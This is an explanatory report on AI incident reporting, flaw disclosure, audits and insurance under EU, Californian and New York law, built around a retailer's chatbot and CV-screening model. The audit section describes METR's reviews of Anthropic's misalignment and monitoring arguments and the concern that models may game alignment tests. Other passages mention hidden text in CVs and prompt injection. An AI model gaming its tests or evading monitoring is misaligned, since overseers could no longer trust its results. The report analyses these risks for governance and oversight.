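The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers to report incidents in which a high-risk system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't require them to report near misses, although OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the duty as also covering harm that a system "may cause".

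It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones three sections of the Act, including the one that contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, but doesn't mention Article 73. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to report on before December 2027, and a regulator could answer that the date for Article 73 never changed. The draft guidance in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) doesn't settle this, because it was issued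 in September 2025, before the amendment.

California's reporting threshold is much higher. Critical safety incidents include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the enacted text also counts serious injuries. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, requires the model's developer to report, so a retailer that rents the model doesn't have to.

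New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The public will also be able to report these incidents to the state, according to IRMI.

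### One event against the deadlines

Suppose the retailer's supplier replaces the chatbot's model on Monday morning. On Tuesday a customer asks how to remove limescale. The chatbot recommends mixing an acidic cleaner with bleach, which releases chlorine gas, and the customer spends two nights in hospital. A relative complains at 10:00 on Thursday.

By 10:40 the retailer has blocked questions about cleaning products and asked the supplier what changed. By 15:00 staff have found similar advice in 130 conversations since Monday. They warn the 90 customers who were logged in. They can't identify the other 40, so they put a notice on the website and in the chat window.

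The GDPR deadline doesn't apply, because no security breach has affected anyone's personal data. If the log search also showed that the chatbot had given one customer another customer's address, the retailer would probably have a breach to assess, and any report would be due by 15:00 on Sunday.

NIS2 is less clear. Suppose the retailer also runs a marketplace large enough for the directive to apply. The directive covers events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The supplier was entitled to change the model, so nothing was compromised under the narrow meaning of integrity. Dangerous advice might count under the broad meaning, and considerable harm to other people is one test of whether an incident is significant. If the incident qualifies, the early warning would be due by 10:00 on Friday, so the retailer should call its lawyer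 on Thursday morning instead of waiting for a full investigation.

The hospital stay might count as serious harm to health under the AI Act, but a shop's customer service chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. If a high-risk medical chatbot gave the same advice and the reporting duty applied, the company that sold it would have up to 15 days to report, or 10 if the customer died. California's law doesn't cover a single injury caused by bad advice, and New York's law is not yet in force.

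So someone could be hospitalised without any of these five laws clearly requiring a report, though product safety law or a contract might. But an employee who e-mails applicants' CVs to the wrong firm may have to report it within 72 hours. The retailer should therefore set its own deadlines for AI incidents, such as a same-day deadline for warning customers about anything that could injure them.

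The screening model could eventually trigger a legal duty to report even if it injures no one. Recruitment is listed in Annex III, and unlawful age discrimination could count as a breach of fundamental rights law. The supplier would normally make the report, but only the retailer has the selection rates needed to detect the problem, so the contract should set a deadline for the retailer to share them.

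### Why these flaws get no identifier and a severity score of zero

Security teams track software weaknesses by CVE number, so that a supplier and its customers know they are discussing the same weakness. The numbers come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, run by MITRE, a US non-profit. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the programme's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that marks down applicants over fifty doesn't meet that definition, because there is nothing for an attacker to exploit.

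Severity scores have the same limit. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates weaknesses out of 10. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that assessors choose from fixed categories, each of which has a numerical value. In version 3.1, the calculation of impact starts from

impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If all three are 0, the impact is 0, and the system then sets the whole score to 0. An applicant who hides text in a CV causes a low loss of integrity and needs no special access, which gives a score of 5.3. The bias against older applicants scores 0, however many people it affects. A security team that works through its list in order of severity would never reach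 it.

Cattell and colleagues identify further differences from ordinary software. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so one misclassified e-mail is weak evidence of a flaw in a spam filter, but a repeatable way to get past the filter matters. A report of bias has to be statistically valid, but the person who sends it may have picked unrepresentative examples. When a model runs on a supplier's servers, users often can't see which version they are using, and nobody outside can reproduce a fault after the supplier fixes it.

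NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends the narrow definition. It argues that CVE numbers exist to track specific, fixable weaknesses, and that numbering a property shared by all models would not help anyone fix it. It would assign numbers to weaknesses in the software around a model, with a possible exception for deliberately poisoned models. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them off the list, but the argument is reasonable. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record a similar view from the programme's AI working group, which found that most issues arise in applications. The group was drafting guidance on when prompt injection should get a number.

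Suppliers' own reporting programmes can exclude the same flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that seven AI vendors exclude reports where the "attack" results from expected model behaviour. According to the vendor Spektion, OWASP's new scoring system for AI, then at version 0.8, adjusts a published CVE's CVSS score for what an agent can do. That may help with prompt injection, but an unfair ranking has no CVE score to adjust.

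### Proposals for disclosing AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process in 2024. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, so a flaw can occur without an attacker. The supplier first publishes a document called a model card, which describes what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the supplier won't fix. A user who finds behaviour that contradicts the card submits the inputs and outputs. The supplier checks the examples and decides whether they show a flaw. If the supplier rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine data that the supplier wants to keep confidential. Once the supplier accepts a flaw, automated tests check later versions for it.

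Suppose the screening model's card includes a promise of equal treatment by age. The retailer could submit its selection rates, and the supplier could answer that the older applicants were less qualified. The panel could then ask both for evidence.

The main weakness is that the supplier writes the standard by which others judge it, so if its card is vague, there is little to contradict. Cattell and colleagues would partly correct this by extending the standard to any use that becomes common, even if the supplier never intended it. They planned a pilot, and in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell called the process untested and wrote that parts of it were being tried out at a public red-teaming event.

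Security researchers and AI researchers then worked on the idea together. At a 2024 workshop, participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended centres that route each report to every developer it concerns, as well as legal protection for testers who act in good faith.

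*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned these proposals into a working tool. The researchers first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Five accept only vulnerabilities or security incidents, so they would not take a report of an unfair ranking. Only three allow anonymous reports, and the forms range from 7 fields to 53. They also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

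FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw, under a broad definition that draws on Cattell and colleagues and on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. Users first state on the form whether harm has already happened, whether someone could misuse the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to send. Only six fields are compulsory. Users can then send the same report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies.

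Carnegie Mellon reports that FLARE-AI now connects to the system its CERT Coordination Center uses for software vulnerabilities. Staff there review the reports, contact affected suppliers and can issue CVE numbers. This is progress for flaws like prompt injection. A report about age bias can now reach the supplier and an incident database, but it won't qualify for a CVE number under the current definition. FLARE-AI also doesn't format reports for regulators, so the retailer can't use it to meet a legal deadline. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers but did not measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster handling.

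### What incident collections show

Statistics on AI failures usually come from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from these collections, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to classify the responses the articles described. They could classify 6,893 of the entries.

The researchers started from MIT's list of measures for reducing AI risk and had to add four categories: correcting or restricting a system, legal action, financial measures such as compensation, and avoidance or denial. Between 76.9% and 80.5% of the classified entries in each collection included at least one of these additions. A company that plans its response from a list of preventive safeguards will therefore leave out much of what happens after a failure. The articles can't show whether the responses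 worked, or even whether the companies carried them out.

This study doesn't sort failures by cause, and other sources don't clearly separate intent, accident and attack. Popchanovska and colleagues describe the MIT AI Risk Repository as a database of more than 1,600 formulations of risk. The share of those about accidents would measure how often writers discuss accidents, which may have little to do with how often accidents happen. Huwyler's classification of reported incidents comes closer. It puts 61% under misuse, but that category includes both attacks and employees' use of unapproved tools, so 61% is not the share caused by attacks.

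Even if press reports were classified perfectly, they would not give true rates, because some failures are more newsworthy than others. Suppose companies have 900 accidents and 100 attacks in a year, and journalists report one accident in 100 and one attack in five. The collection would contain 9 accidents and 20 attacks, so attacks would make up 69% of the entries but only 10% of the failures. Harms that victims don't notice are especially likely to be missing. For example, applicants who don't know that a model rejected them can't report it. The collections also don't record how often people used AI without trouble, so a rising count may only mean that more people use AI or that more journalists write about it.

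Mandatory reporting could eventually provide better figures. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025), but only for critical safety incidents, which will probably be rare.

The retailer can do better with its own records because it knows how many answers its chatbot gives. It can log each failure with its cause, or "unknown" if staff can't tell, and note whether a complaint, a test or an alarm revealed it. If it found 12 harmful answers in a month with 1.2 million answers, the known rate would be one in 100,000. The true rate is probably higher, and the retailer can compare one month with the next only if it searches equally hard in both.

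## What regulators, auditors and insurers can add

The retailer's records can show how often its AI systems fail, but the retailer decides what to record and whether to act on what it finds. The head of recruitment could learn that the screening model passes fewer older applicants and keep using it. A regulator can forbid the retailer from doing so. An outside auditor can tell applicants and business partners whether the retailer's figures are true, and an insurer can pay for harm the retailer couldn't afford to put right.

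### What the EU AI Act requires besides cybersecurity

The EU AI Act places its main duties on providers, the companies that develop a high-risk AI system or sell it under their own name. For the screening model, the provider is the supplier. The retailer is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* lists the provider's duties by article, and Article 15 combines three of them:

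| Duty | What the provider has to do | What that could mean for the screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Treat unfair rejection as a risk, even if it costs the supplier nothing |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Use sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Check that the hiring records include enough people over fifty |
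| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it | Let recruiters overrule a score |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and declare it to users | State how often the model is wrong |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Cope with errors and faults | Handle a CV with an unusual layout |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Resist outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour | Resist hidden text in a CV |

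Only the last row of the table concerns attackers. A supplier could block all hidden text and still breach the duty on data if its records included hardly anyone over fifty.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes the separation explicit. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This does not count towards Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements, or towards the other three articles.

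As a deployer, the retailer has fewer duties. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training, and monitor how the system works. The amendment also newly allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. They must protect the data, record why they needed it, and delete it afterwards. Under the regulation, this permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

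One of the conditions bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, so a retailer that relies on this permission should ask its lawyer before letting an outside auditor match ethnicity to the model's decisions. The condition doesn't affect the comparison by age, which uses no specially protected data.

Regulators can also demand evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can order access to a system, inspect premises, seal records and appoint outside experts. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. National authorities supervise deployers such as the retailer, unless the deployer belongs to the same group as the provider.

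However, the Act does not require an independent assessor to examine the screening model before sale; the supplier of a recruitment system assesses it itself. Among the high-risk uses in Annex III, independent assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, currently cover only biometric systems, such as facial recognition.

### The dates now in force

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and left this timetable:

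| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses; a duty to support AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of generated content by systems already on the market in August |
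| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Some recruitment systems may be exempt from the duties even after December 2027. If a system was on the market before that date, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only once its design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market from the sale of the first unit of its type and model. If the supplier first sold the retailer's version in 2025 and leaves its design alone, the retailer could still be using it in 2030 without those duties applying. Lawyers will probably dispute whether retraining a model on new hiring records changes its design. The retailer can avoid the argument by writing the duties on data, oversight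 and accuracy into its next contract.

### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that turn a law's general duties into specific requirements. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the duties it covers. Without such standards, the provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and defend that choice to a regulator.

The European Union cites delays in these standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The regulation requires the Commission to have support ready in time but sets no deadline for the standards themselves. The deadline for guidance on how to monitor systems after sale is 2 September 2027, three months before the recruitment duties begin. A supplier that waits for the guidance would have little time to design its tests and collect results.

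### The contrast with the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Act. NIST's AI RMF is voluntary, although federal agencies refer to it. Colorado's original AI law let companies cite the framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. An American employer's duties therefore come mainly from general laws on discrimination and consumer protection, and from local rules such as New York City's bias audits. Those general laws are usually enforced after someone complains, whereas the EU duties require work before a system goes on sale.

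### Whether the law costs too much

Companies object most often to the cost of compliance, and the European Union accepts that the burden has been "heavier than expected". Some scholars add that the spending is misdirected. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports their complaint that the Act classifies systems by listed purpose instead of measured risk and relies heavily on procedure.

The amendment partly addresses this objection by simplifying documents for smaller companies. The Act also lets companies cover AI risks in the risk and quality systems they already run under product law, which is close to what the retailer is doing with its security register. The tests can also be quick. The retailer's blind reading of 400 rejected CVs takes about 20 hours at three minutes each. The objection therefore applies more to the paperwork than to the testing, and both are less of a burden for a company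 that already tests its systems.

### What an AI auditor has to see

A security auditor at the retailer asks who can change the screening model, reads the access review and checks that the backups work. An AI auditor also needs a record of each decision the model made, including the applicant's age and the model version used, and the results of tests that went badly. For the chatbot, the auditor needs the full conversation log and permission to choose which conversations to grade.

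That permission matters because a company can mislead an auditor without lying. Suppose the retailer's graders report wrong answers in 12 of 600 conversations, or 2%. The auditor draws another 300 conversations from the same period and finds wrong answers in 15, or 5%. The z-score for the difference is about 2.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The graders may have been lenient, or someone may have left difficult conversations out of the first sample. An auditor who checked only the paperwork for the 600 would have confirmed the lower figure.

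The most detailed recent proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for auditors to assess developers of the most capable models for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The auditors would inspect the inside of models, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and would interview staff. They would examine the company as a whole, because a model that does well in isolation may still cause harm through the software around it or poor management decisions.

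Most outside assessments today use public information and products. When developers do share more, they usually negotiate the terms privately and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much trust a particular audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
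|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Best current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and practices, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
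| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

So even the best audits available when the proposal appeared could not rule out serious deception by the company.

Under the proposal, an audit would also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. The retailer could include the same rule in its own contracts. A finding that the chatbot gives wrong answers 2% of the time should expire when the supplier replaces the model, even if the audit is only a week old.

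An audit of the model's developer would not replace an audit of the retailer. A developer could reach AAL-2 even if a recruitment supplier used its model in a tool that marks down applicants over fifty, because the developer's auditors would have no reason to examine that tool's decisions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried something like this with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also expects its monitoring and other safeguards to stop much of the harm that could remain.

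Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that argument for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

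A finding that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can quickly become outdated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If a company relies on a model being too weak to do serious damage, it needs a new review whenever the model gets much stronger.

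The October review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Even so, the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

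In the November assessment METR saw much more, but could publish less of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves outsiders unable to check METR's reasoning. This matters more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it, so another expert might have read it differently. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

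More access can also lead to sharper disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

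If one of the retailer's own suppliers shares an audit summary, the retailer should ask what the auditor saw, what the supplier removed, and whether the conclusion depends on the missing material. A supplier may need to hide its training data from competitors, but it has a less obvious reason to hide selection rates by age from a customer.

### Whether auditors can be independent

Critics worry that auditors will come to serve the companies they examine, a problem known as capture. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence and staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some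 close personal relationships as conflicts of interest.

Anthropic has since changed the terms. In October it announced that six METR staff had begun to receive nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This resolves the objection about publication but not the one about authority, since Anthropic chose to grant the access and could presumably end it.

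METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An auditor without legal powers can therefore still get a company to change what it publishes. Changing a company's conduct is harder, and the AI Office's powers look more useful for that.

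Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw a firm's accreditation. The paper's many contributors include people with an interest in the outcome, such as staff of METR and of a company that insures AI, but the measures would also restrict those organisations.

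*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature and that AI companies should first make more of their evidence public. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. Models may also score well on alignment tests because they learned in training to game them.

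That objection is strong for the risks METR studies but much weaker for the retailer's. Statisticians have well-established ways to compare selection rates and to estimate a chatbot's error rate from a sample, so an auditor could start checking those figures now.

### Why a cyber policy may not pay

Insurance can pay for harm that remains after the retailer has done everything else, but a policy covers only the events it names. Cyber policies generally cover security breaches and leaks of personal data, and some also cover accidental computer system failures. When the screening model marks down older applicants, no breach has occurred and no system has failed, so the policy may not cover the harm.

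The retailer may have other policies that help. The details depend on the wording, but the position might look like this:

| Event | Cyber policy triggered by a breach | Other cover |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies CVs | Probably pays | Rarely needed |
| Coding agent deletes data it may delete | Pays only if it also covers accidental loss | Probably none |
| Chatbot promises refunds that policy rules out | Probably doesn't pay | Probably none |
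| Model marks down applicants over fifty | Probably doesn't pay | Employment practices policy, if applicants bring claims |
| Chatbot's cleaning advice puts a customer in hospital | Probably doesn't pay | General liability policy, unless it excludes AI |

The exception in the last row has become more important. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which normally pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for wrongs such as defamation. An exclusion applies only if the insurer adds it to the policy, so a company should check for one at each renewal.

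If an American retailer's insurer added the broad exclusion, the customer in hospital could still sue, but the retailer would have to pay any damages itself. Its cyber policy would not cover them either, because nobody had attacked the chatbot.

When an insurance policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer and policyholder don't know whether it covers AI-related losses until someone makes a claim. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly, "one way or the other", on insurers' requests to exclude AI from policies, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier developers.

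### What the new AI policies cover

Insurers have begun to sell separate cover for AI that performs badly. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched one such policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The insurer first assesses the AI system, and the policy covers certain losses if the system performs worse than expected.

This kind of policy works better for drift than for faults present from the start. Suppose the retailer's chatbot gives wrong answers 2% of the time at the assessment, and the policy pays once the rate exceeds 5%. At 40,000 answers a day, wrong answers could rise from 800 to 2,000 a day before the cover applied. If the screening model has marked down older applicants since the retailer bought it, its performance hasn't fallen, so the retailer would need cover for discrimination claims instead.

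Before paying for such a policy, the retailer should find out who measures the error rate and what happens when the supplier changes the model. If the cover lapses after any unapproved update, and the supplier updates without notice, the retailer could lose its insurance without knowing. It should also compare the policy's limit with its worst-case loss. A £1 million limit would be ample for wrong refunds of up to £50 each, but perhaps not for claims by thousands of rejected applicants.

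### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers set prices from past claims, but they have few for AI. Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies for a year and receives no claims. By the rule of three, the true chance of a claim could still be as high as 1.5% a year. If an average claim costs £2 million, the expected loss for each company is between zero and £30,000 a year. With 20,000 companies and no claims, the upper limit would fall to £300. An insurer with only 200 customers has to guess, and may charge careful companies far too much.

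The companies' losses may also arrive together, whereas fires rarely burn down 200 shops in different towns on the same day. If all 200 companies rent the same model and a faulty update harms customers of every one, the insurer could owe £400 million. Premiums of £30,000 each bring in £6 million a year, so it would take nearly 67 years of premiums to cover that loss.

When insurers have little data, they can start with low coverage limits and short contracts, and cap how many customers depend on one model. They can also require better evidence, such as a graded sample of the chatbot's answers every quarter. An insurer learns more about the retailer from these samples than from years of waiting for claims. The requirement might also lead management to pay for tests it had put off.

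This works less well for harm that victims don't notice. If the screening model wrongly rejects older applicants and none of them sues the retailer, the insurer loses nothing and has little reason to ask about age.
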